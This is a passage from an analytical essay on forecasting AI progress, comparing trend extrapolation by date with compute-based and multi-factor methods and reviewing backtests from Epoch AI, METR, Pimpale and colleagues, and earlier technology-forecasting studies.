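The last expression is Moore's law with a yearly rate of w·r. For solar panels, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports an r of 0.318 and a w of 0.380, which gives a predicted rate of 0.121 a year. The rate measured directly from prices is also 0.121.

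Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, again supplying the true production figures, and Wright's law again did only slightly better. When one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. The researchers also derived a formula for the expected error of Wright's law. Under this formula, forecasts are more accurate when past production grew erratically, because it is then easier to estimate how strongly cost responds to production. But cumulative production rarely grows erratically, because one good or bad year barely changes a running total.

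Some studies do favor one method over the other. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth in which experience curves did far better than a time trend. They also cite work by Magee and others that favors the time trend, because costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since lower prices can raise production by leading people to buy more.

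For AI, these results suggest that compute and the date should forecast about equally well as long as compute grows steadily. Backtests that compare the two can check this directly. The technology data provide much less evidence about what happens when growth stops being steady. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database has too few cases of unsteady growth to separate the two laws. They also suspect that Moore's law would do worse over longer periods, because information technology has improved faster than exponentially over the long run.

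### How errors grow with the forecast horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large an error to expect from a simple extrapolation after a given number of years. They modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent in this model, so a forecast starts from the latest value rather than from a line fitted through all past values.

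Let m be the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and τ the number of years ahead. With errors measured in units of the typical yearly shock, as estimated from the same m changes, the expected squared error is:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated yearly drift, which builds up over time. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data reach back, and beyond that the drift term is larger. The fraction at the front accounts for uncertainty about the size of the shocks.

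Here is how this would apply to the time horizon, with an invented yearly shock of 0.5 doublings:

| Yearly changes observed | Years ahead | Typical error in doublings | Error in time at 207 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.2 | 8 months |
| 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 15 months |
| 16 | 5 | 1.4 | 9 months |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because shocks tended to persist, with one good year making another more likely. When the formula allowed for that persistence, its predicted errors agreed with the actual ones. On this evidence, the errors in the table should be about 1.4 times as large as shown.

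Forecasts always improved with more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest history that enough technologies had. This suggests that rates of improvement were fairly stable. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at the longest horizons, but the bias was small enough to be due to chance for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

The sample makes trend extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had shown no statistically significant improvement. One of these was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. The error rates therefore apply to technologies that kept improving, and a forecaster working at the time could not have known which ones would.

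Changing units are another difficulty. A television today is a very different product from one made in 1960, so the fall in price understates the improvement. Farmer and Lafond think that consistent units would make progress look more predictable. The problem is worse in AI because its benchmarks saturate so quickly.

AI's rate of improvement is also outside the range in the sample. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with the logarithm of its cost falling by 0.84 a year. At METR's doubling time of 207 days, the logarithm of AI's time horizon rises by about 1.2 a year. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, with a typical yearly shock of 0.83 for DNA sequencing compared with 0.02 for milk. If AI follows this pattern, forecasts of it will have unusually large errors.

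The shape of the formula probably applies to AI better than its numbers do. AI records are short, and a short record makes long-range forecasts unreliable because the growth rate is uncertain. Farmer and Lafond expected that adding data on production, research spending and patents to the trend would improve accuracy considerably, and they offered their method as a benchmark for others to beat.

### Simple and complex methods in other fields

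Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, make a much broader case for simplicity. They reviewed 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. The simple method was better or about as good in 81 of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had 27% larger errors on average.

However, the 27% does not measure the effect of adding variables. Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, and they explicitly exclude the number of variables from their definition. When they asked other researchers for contrary evidence, most of the studies suggested were about the number of variables, so Green and Armstrong left those studies out. They also call their estimates crude, because the papers they reviewed define simplicity in different ways.

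The papers on causal models are the most relevant here. In 19 of their 23 comparisons, the simpler method was better or similar. In one, by Fildes and others, ten econometric models forecast air passenger traffic one to three years ahead. Exponential smoothing, which extends a series from a weighted average of its past values, had errors 10.8% smaller, even though the econometric models used more information. In another, a regression with one causal variable forecast the audiences of televised sporting events with errors 37% smaller than those of two more complicated regressions. All three regressions were fitted to only 34 past broadcasts, and AI forecasters often have similarly small samples.

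Yet one of their strongest examples favours using more variables. Graefe studied nine regression models of US presidential elections, which used 27 different variables between them. Putting all 27 into one model with equal weights cut the error by 48% compared with the typical original model, and by 29% compared with the best one. With equal weights, the forecaster doesn't have to estimate 27 separate effects from a handful of elections, which removes most of the error that SE(b) adds, although the weights themselves are certainly not exactly right.

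This lets AI forecasters use several causes without estimating each one's effect from a few years of data. It works best when the direction of each effect is clear and the inputs are easy to observe before the outcome, as many election indicators are, but future algorithmic progress is harder to observe.

*Is there a golden rule?* (2015), a commentary in the same journal issue, objects to applying such rules automatically. It addresses a related rule, that forecasters should "be conservative", and argues that no single extrapolation method suits every problem.

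### The M competitions

Makridakis and colleagues have run a series of public contests, the M competitions, in which entrants forecast real data that the organisers have held back. Green and Armstrong calculate that the simplest suitable methods had errors 34% smaller than those of more complex methods in the first competition, 27% smaller in the second and about 1% smaller in the third. They suspect the gap narrowed because entrants had learned from earlier results and submitted fewer of the worst complex methods.

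More elaborate methods won the fourth competition, M4. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. According to an earlier summary of the results, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical methods. The winner, a hybrid of statistics and machine learning, had errors nearly 10% smaller than the benchmark, which combined three simple methods. The runner-up averaged seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method.

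More sophisticated methods did not always forecast better. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) reports that all six entries based purely on machine learning did worse than the benchmark. INSEAD Knowledge adds that such methods also did worse than standard statistical ones.

M4 is better evidence for combining forecasts than for adding causal variables, because its methods forecast each series from its past values. Averaging helps because errors partly cancel. If two unbiased forecasts have the same mean squared error and their errors have correlation ρ, the mean squared error of their average is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either forecast. This is a 25% reduction when ρ is 0.5, but only 2.5% when ρ is 0.95.

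An AI forecaster could therefore average a trend line with a multi-factor forecast. Averaging would help little if the multi-factor forecast mostly extrapolated its inputs, because the two forecasts would then tend to be wrong at the same time, as forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws were.

The fifth competition, M5, is the clearest case where extra variables had a fair chance to help. Entrants forecast daily sales of thousands of Walmart products, and the organisers also supplied prices and a calendar of holidays and other events. Machine-learning methods trained on many products at once took the top places.

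Both sources of error in the condition for including a variable were small in M5. The organisers provided Walmart's future prices and event dates, so v was close to zero, and thousands of related sales histories made the effects easier to estimate. AI forecasters have only a few dozen frontier models to learn from, and many of these share techniques and hardware. Compute is the easiest input to predict, because data centres take a long time to build and companies often announce them beforehand. No comparable schedule exists for algorithmic progress.

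## Backtests that set release date against training compute

As long as training compute grows steadily, forecasts based on compute and forecasts based on release date should be about equally accurate, as forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws were. Pimpale and colleagues backtested both approaches on the same benchmark scores.

### Six routes to a score

The data cover 38 open-weight language models (models that anyone can download) released between March 2023 and September 2024. The six benchmarks test instruction following (IFEval), mixed reasoning (BBH), competition mathematics (MATH Level 5), graduate-level science (GPQA), reasoning about long stories (MuSR) and academic knowledge (MMLU-PRO).

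Two of the six routes go directly from x, which is either the release date or the logarithm of compute, to a score:

score = σ(a·x + b)

The other four first predict a general measure of capability, z, and then turn that into a score:

z = c·x + d, then score = σ(e·z + f)

One choice of z is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The other is the first principal component (PC-1), the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much variation between models as possible. The researchers used only frontier models to fit the line from x to z, but used all models to fit the S-curve from z to the score. Going through z therefore lets weaker models help determine the shape of the S-curve.

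Raw compute is a poor basis for comparison, because developers often train small models on far more data than is efficient so that they will be cheap to run. Pimpale and colleagues corrected for this. From a model's number of parameters N and training tokens D, they calculated its expected loss (its error in predicting text) with a published formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They then found the smallest amount of compute, about 6ND, that would reach the same loss, and used that figure instead.

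### Predicting one model and predicting the frontier

The first test covered all later models, strong and weak. The researchers predicted each model's scores from a single fact about it:

| Known fact | RMSE (1 = 100 points) |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

Training compute predicted scores clearly better than release date did. PC-1 and Elo did better still, but they can be measured only after a model has been built and tested. On their own, they can therefore estimate an existing model's missing score but can't forecast a future model's.

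The second test ran all six routes from start to finish and counted errors on frontier models only:

| Route | RMSE from compute | RMSE from date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Forecasts made directly from release date and from training compute were nearly equally accurate, and release date gave the better forecast with either intermediate measure. Going through Elo made the compute forecast much worse, and the researchers don't explain why.

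The two results are compatible. Release date is a poor guide to any one model's score, because companies release large and small models at the same time. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B came out within days of each other in September 2024, but scored 56% and 17% on MMLU-PRO. A forecast based on release date would be nearly the same for both, while one based on compute can differ because the larger model used about 144 times as much raw compute.

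Models like Llama-3.2-1B are never on the frontier by release date. Most models on the frontier used close to the most training compute of any model at the time, so their release dates already provide most of the information that compute would add. Release date also reflects improvements in algorithms, which training compute does not.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated the size of these effects in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by regressing the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models on compute, release period and developer. Ten times as much compute raised the logit of the score by 0.79. Algorithmic progress shared across the field between the first and last periods had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or roughly 0.4 logits a year. An increase of one logit raises the score by up to 25 percentage points, and the effect is largest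 at a score of 50%.

| Forecast | What it misses | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Date, for any model | a 144-fold difference in compute | 1.7 |
| Date, for a frontier model | twice the usual compute for its date | 0.24 |
| Compute, from a curve fitted to models a year older | a year of algorithmic progress | 0.4 |

The 1.7 in the top row is close to the actual gap of 1.8 logits between the two September models. With errors of these sizes, compute predicts an arbitrary model better, and release date predicts the frontier better. The difference is smaller in practice because a compute curve fitted to several years of frontier models also captures some of the algorithmic progress. This may be why the direct routes gave such similar results.

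Compute also had the advantage that production had in the tests of Wright's law, because the researchers used the later models' actual figures.

### How few frontier models there were

The finding that release date predicts frontier performance better than training compute rests on very few models. According to the scores in the paper's appendix, nine of the 38 models set a record on MMLU-PRO when they came out. Five of these were in the earliest group, which the researchers used only for fitting. That left four to predict: Qwen1.5-32B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B.

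Some of the other benchmarks had even fewer. On MuSR, a DeepSeek model scored 51% in January 2024, and no later model in the dataset beat it. On MATH, the last record was Qwen2-72B's 38% in June 2024. The dataset lists its successor, Qwen2.5-72B, at 1%, almost certainly because of a grading fault. The same few models also set records on several benchmarks, so six benchmarks provide much less than six times the evidence of one. One or two unusual models could account for the gap between 0.082 and 0.105.

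The two columns probably don't cover the same models either. Pimpale and colleagues define a separate frontier for each input. A model is on the date frontier if no earlier model scored higher, and on the compute frontier if no model trained with less compute did. Microsoft's Phi-3-small, which scored 45% on MMLU-PRO, is on the compute frontier but not the date frontier, because Llama-3-70B, released a few days earlier with more compute, scored 52%.

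Some of the test windows were only two months long, so the backtest gives little idea of how accurate any of the routes would be a year ahead, roughly the range of the forecasts the researchers later published.

### The forecasts for January 2026

For these forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the method that predicts Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, which was the second best in the backtest. They couldn't use compute because developers no longer published it for most frontier models, and they preferred Elo to PC-1 because nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating.

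They tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems, and on Cybench, which has 40 tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. In their simple setup, they gave each model a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. For the "best setup" forecasts, they added the highest public scores, many of which came from agents built specially for the benchmark. METR supplied scores for RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems where the starting code scores 0 and a human expert baseline scores 1.

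| Benchmark and setup | Forecast for January 2026 | Best result at the end of 2025 | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple | 54% | 74.4% | +20 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, best | 87% | 80.9% | −6 points |
| Cybench, simple | 55% | none comparable | – |
| Cybench, best | 66% | 82% | +16 points |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13, on five of the seven tasks | at least +0.08 |

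The 80.9% comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which reviews a survey of forecasters. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists the public leaderboard's entries by date, and these had reached 79.2% by 5 December 2025. The survey accepted only single attempts, so, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, it had rejected an early score of 71.7% for OpenAI's o3 that was the best of five tries.

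Pimpale and colleagues expected the best setup to reach 90% around March 2026. Their curve reached 81% around October 2025, so progress was about three months behind at the turn of the year.

The forecast of 87% for a single agent may have been too high because its S-curve rises towards 100%, while some of the benchmark's problems are faulty. Epoch AI cites analyses that put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and all the models it has run on the benchmark have together solved only 87% of the problems. Epoch AI still doubts that faulty problems kept the actual score down to about 80%.

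Weak tests, by contrast, inflate scores. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* and found that about one in five accepted solutions was wrong. Under the stricter tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The forecast was for scores under the original tests, so its grade doesn't change, but both the forecast and the outcome overstate how many problems AI could solve.

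For the simple setup, the closest match is a version of the benchmark in which models get only a command line. Yu and colleagues report late-2025 scores of 74.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 74.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 71.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. These runs had fewer tools than the simple setup but could go on for more than 50 messages, so the comparison is inexact. Still, the forecast curve for the simple setup doesn't reach 74% until late 2026, so the result came almost a year earlier than forecast.

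The two SWE-bench forecasts missed in opposite directions because the gap between the setups narrowed. Pimpale and colleagues had extended the two trends separately, which implied a gap of 33 points in January 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 33% in the simple setup and 62% in the best public agent that used the model, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 74% with only a command line and 79% in a leaderboard agent. Newer models apparently benefit much less from a specially built agent, although better simple setups may account for part of the change.

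The 82% score on Cybench is for models that did each task without guidance on the intermediate steps. It beat the best-setup forecast by six or seven tasks out of 40 and came about six months early. There seems to be no comparable result for the simple setup, but the simple-setup forecast was probably too low as well, because the choice of setup had made much less difference on Cybench than on SWE-bench.

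The RE-Bench result is only partly comparable with METR's earlier scores, because Gemini 3 Pro was tested on only five of the seven tasks and the earlier scores came from runs with little effort to get the best out of the models. But if Gemini 3 Pro had made no progress on the other two tasks, its average over all seven would still have been 0.81, above the forecast of 0.73. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also describes clear gains over Gemini 2.5, especially on two of the tasks. It is therefore fairly certain that the forecast was too low, but not by how much.

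Three of the four forecasts that can be scored were too low, and the fourth, for the benchmark closest to saturation, was too high. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. Only two of their 17 models, o1-mini and o1, were reasoning models, so the fitted trends could barely reflect the shift to such models.

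Forecasts from pretraining compute, the only kind of compute in the backtest, would probably have missed the change too. The researchers published forecasts only from release date, so the 2025 results can't show which input would have predicted them better.

### Other tests of compute, data and model size

Owen (2024) had earlier tried to predict scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, from compute in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen could predict the average score over many tasks but not the scores on individual tasks.

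*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the principal component approach that Pimpale and colleagues later adopted. Across 77 models from 21 families, three components captured about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. Within a family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute.

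Ruan and colleagues then fitted curves to the 47 models with the least compute and predicted the other 30. The components predicted the larger models' scores on several hard tasks much better than compute did. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up well. These were forward tests of whether scores on one set of benchmarks predict scores on another. They didn't test any forecast of when a given capability would arrive, because the method needs a new model's scores on standard benchmarks before it can predict anything else.

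A larger backtest on the six benchmarks that Pimpale and colleagues used gives more support for compute as a predictor. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of open models to fit a curve that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should score below. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, and did this three times. The share of later models below the curve differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a baseline that ignored compute.

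That baseline was a flat line, however, so the test did not compare compute with a trend over time. Zhang and colleagues also predicted only about three months ahead and stayed within the range of compute covered by earlier models. The curve was stable on four of the benchmarks, but on MATH newer models kept scoring above it.

In a separate analysis, they estimated that the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose over the whole period from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Model size is therefore a poor predictor of scores unless the release date is also known, even on MMLU-Pro, where the curve relating compute to score held steady. This is probably partly because developers now train small models on much more data, which raises their training compute but not their size.

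*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less compute to predict the results of the one trained with the most. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute, and became unreliable beyond that. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months, at which rate a hundredfold increase takes about five years. But the backtest covered only one set of models on one benchmark, and training methods at the frontier are unlikely to stay the same for five years.

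Details of the training data can also improve predictions. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) predicted the scores of 92 open models, first from size and number of training tokens, then with added details of architecture and data, such as the share of code in the training data. The added details reduced the error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. On MMLU, an older version of MMLU-PRO, the average error was 12.3 points when guessing the median score, 4.0 when using size and tokens, and 3.5 when using the other details as well.

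Liu and colleagues divided the models at random rather than by date, and chose a method suited to filling gaps between known models. Their result is good evidence for using several inputs to predict the performance of a model whose design is already known, but it gives no evidence that the same inputs would improve a forecast of next year's frontier models, because nobody yet knows how much of their training data will be code.

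As long as compute grows steadily, it can cause most of the progress and still add little to a forecast by date. The regression by Mertens and colleagues is therefore compatible with the backtest, in which release date predicted better at the frontier, even though the two patterns are nearly the reverse of each other. In the regression, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, but only about a third of the variation across all models. Mertens and colleagues think that frontier progress might slow if compute growth did.

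### The effect of undisclosed compute

All of these comparisons rely mainly on open models, because developers rarely publish the compute behind their leading closed ones. The "frontier" in the backtest is therefore the frontier of open models. The highest-rated model there, Qwen2.5-72B, had an Elo of 1259, while a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from the month before had 1285. Ruan and colleagues likewise had no compute figures for GPT-4 or Claude 2 when they predicted how the two would do on tests of AI agents, so they couldn't run the comparison with compute.

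Outside estimates of training compute only partly fill the gap. Using the coefficient from Mertens and colleagues, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three shifts the predicted score by 0.38 logits, or about nine points for a score near 50%. This is nearly as large as the effect of a year of algorithmic progress. Random errors also flatten the fitted relationship between compute and scores, which makes compute look less useful than it is.

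Even an accurate pretraining figure would now be incomplete, because it leaves out the compute used to train models to reason and the compute they use while answering. Information about training data is scarce too. The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gives Google 0 for disclosing how it acquires its training data. Every model's release date is public, so researchers can still backtest a trend over time on frontier models, but to backtest a trend against compute they have to use estimates for most of those models.

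## Backtests that compare straight lines with accelerating curves

Forecasters who extend a trend by date have to choose its shape. A straight line, a line that bends once and a curve that keeps getting steeper can all fit the same past results closely but give very different forecasts.

### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 study tested this choice on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. The researchers fitted eight curves to each, where y is the score and t is the time in years since the first observation:

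| Curve | Formula | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | one for each kind of model |
| Piecewise line | one line, or a line with one break | changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
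| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at date t₀ |

For the time horizon, y is a logarithm, so the single line represents exponential growth and every model listed below the piecewise line represents faster-than-exponential growth.

The researchers fitted the curves to expanding windows of data and scored their forecasts, mainly six months ahead. The reasoning split did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Its line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the results don't establish a precise growth rate.

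A single straight line did best on WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the trend. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct results, and progress may not have sped up where checking is harder.

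None of the eight curves approaches a ceiling, so the study could not have found that one fits best.

### One added variable

The reasoning split needs only one fact besides the date. Let r be 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for any other:

y = a + bt + r·(c + dt)

The numbers c and d give reasoning models their own level and slope. This is a very small multi-factor forecast, with one cause and four fitted numbers. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI put the slopes at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

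The variable r stands for several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more compute spent on each answer. The update counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so r has been 1 for the whole frontier since then. This makes the forecast a straight line by date again, but with a shorter history.

Nobody could have fitted the second line before September 2024. The researchers also chose this curve in 2026, when they knew where the trend had changed, and an expanding window does not remove that hindsight. After the first releases, a forecaster could reasonably have guessed that r would stay at 1, but estimating the effect of r from a handful of models would have been harder.

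The scores in the September update make it possible to check how soon that estimate became useful. The table gives forecasts for June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5. Each curve is a least-squares fit to the models that had set records by the date shown, starting with GPT-4:

| Curve | Fitted in March 2025 | Fitted in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 153 | 159 |
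| Line through reasoning models only | 163 | 162 |
| Quadratic | 190 | 177 |

By March 2025, three reasoning models had set records, and the line through them rises by 14.5 points a year, almost exactly the later rate. The match was partly luck, because with only three models the 90% interval for the slope runs from −15 to 44. A forecaster who had drawn the line in December 2024, through the only two models then available, would have forecast 177. This test also uses scores as of September 2026, which differ somewhat from those a forecaster would have seen at the time. Still, the added variable seems to have been worth including from about six months after the change.

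### A break or steady acceleration

After a break, progress continues at a new constant rate, whereas under steady acceleration the rate keeps rising. The quadratic fitted in March 2025 treats the jump of late 2024 as part of a continuing curve. It overshoots badly because it has the ECI growing by 27 points a year in March 2025 and that rate rising by 16 points every year.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to 17 frontier models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The broken line scored 43.6 on AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, compared with 48.8 for a single line (lower is better). It also did better than the single line in 90% of resampled datasets. The analysis did not include a smoothly accelerating curve, so it shows that growth sped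 up but not whether the change was abrupt or gradual.

The date of the break is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. That interval ends before the first reasoning model came out, probably because the fit required the two lines to meet. Such a fit can't represent a sudden jump, so it bends earlier. The reasoning split doesn't have this constraint.

Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their scale. That is 1.95 times as fast, just under the factor of two they set for declaring an acceleration. In simulations, their method usually detected a real doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also found an acceleration in 38% of the simulated series that had none. They therefore recommend using the method only as a prompt for further investigation.

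They also tested a forecast by fitting a straight line to frontier models released up to September 2024. The line came out "slightly" too low over the following year, when every new frontier model was a reasoning model. The miss may have been larger than that. Growth of 0.35 units a year would have taken Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.81 in June 2024 to about 2.2 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65. At the faster rate, that gap is nearly eight months of progress. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose the worst cutoff date for a straight line, so the error is closer to the worst case than to a typical one.

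### Four curves through the same time horizons

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalyses METR's results with a Bayesian version of item response theory. Moss estimated task difficulty, model ability and the trend together, whereas METR fits a line to horizons it has already estimated. Moss also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability: a line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. They fitted the data about equally well, but they disagree about when the 50% horizon will reach a given length:

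| Curve | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

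The linear and quadratic curves predict dates 10 months apart for a one-month time horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. Growing from one month to 125 years takes about ten and a half doublings. The linear curve has a constant doubling time of 4.3 months, so it takes almost four years to get there, while the quadratic curve takes about two because its doubling time keeps shrinking.

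The dates appear to be based on a month of about 730 calendar hours. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours. The linear curve would reach that length about nine months sooner, but the curves would still differ.

Moss compared the fits with a leave-one-out score, which hides one result at a time and predicts it from all the others. Those include results from later models, so the score tests how well a curve fills gaps rather than how well it forecasts. An expanding window, which predicts results only from earlier ones, might separate the curves better. Moss's main dataset also starts around the 2024 break, so it includes little of the slower growth that came before. When Moss added older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, but none could closely follow the kink that became visible.

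Korenblit, a data science student who replied to the analysis, then fitted a broken line, and the break fell in early 2024. When Korenblit combined the curves to predict as well as possible, the broken line got 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

The data give even less information about explosive growth. Moss fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a certain date, and the estimate of that date barely moved from the initial assumption. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also finds little support so far for such a curve in METR's horizons. It finds more support in an alternative measure that compares AI's reliability with people's on the same tasks.

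A theoretical argument supports some acceleration. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, and to reach that point, growth must at some stage become faster than exponential. METR (2026) accepts this argument but notes that there is little data on how much faster. The argument also doesn't establish when this would happen, so forecasters can't use it to choose a curve for next year.

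The trend's shape also depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. The frontier time horizon passed through most of that range between March 2023, when GPT-4 reached about 5 minutes, and October 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 30. Horizons therefore grew more than ability did in that period. If the vertical axis showed difficulty instead of the logarithm of human time, the earlier slope would be flatter and the later speed-up sharper.

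The newest points have the most influence on whether a trend seems to curve upwards, and they are also the least certain. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) tried other reasonable ways of relating task length to success. Some lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, or 0.6 doublings, while the estimates for most older models changed less. Lowering the newest points more than the older ones would reduce the apparent acceleration.

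### What an 80% horizon means

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. METR calculates them from the same logistic curve as the 50% horizon h, using its slope β:

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

"80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean that a model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty, or that it completes 80% of all one-hour tasks. Moss calls the first the typical horizon and the second the marginal horizon. The marginal horizon is shorter because, at high success rates, hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, while METR's figure was about 15 minutes.

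Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the official method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits the logistic curve to every attempt at tasks of a given length, so differences in difficulty already flatten it and shorten the 80% horizon. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the marginal definition is the right one. But Barry's Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

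Barry suspected that Moss's model had treated errors in the human completion times as differences in task difficulty. Many of those times are estimates, and only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who completed them. Moss withdrew the claim that METR measures the typical horizon, but also doubted that it measures the marginal one.

Using the marginal horizon delays the one-month date by 11 months with the quadratic curve and by 20 months with the linear curve, from February 2029 to October 2030. The choice of definition can therefore change a forecast as much as the choice of curve does. Moss considered the definition unimportant for forecasting because it shifts the whole trend without changing its slope, and put the effect at no more than about a year, which is true of the quadratic curve but not the linear one.

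### Curves that level off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons themselves rather than to their logarithms. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. They concluded that a plateau was as plausible as continued exponential growth.

The logistic curve fitted past data much better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But this comparison favours the logistic curve because it was fitted to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR's line was fitted to minimise errors in the horizon's logarithm. Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the few longest horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curve only on the data used to fit it.

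Later results test the curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Grok 4, which xAI released about a month after the inflection point, had a horizon of 110 minutes, so the ceiling must be around three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours in November 2025, but its interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is well above the ceiling.

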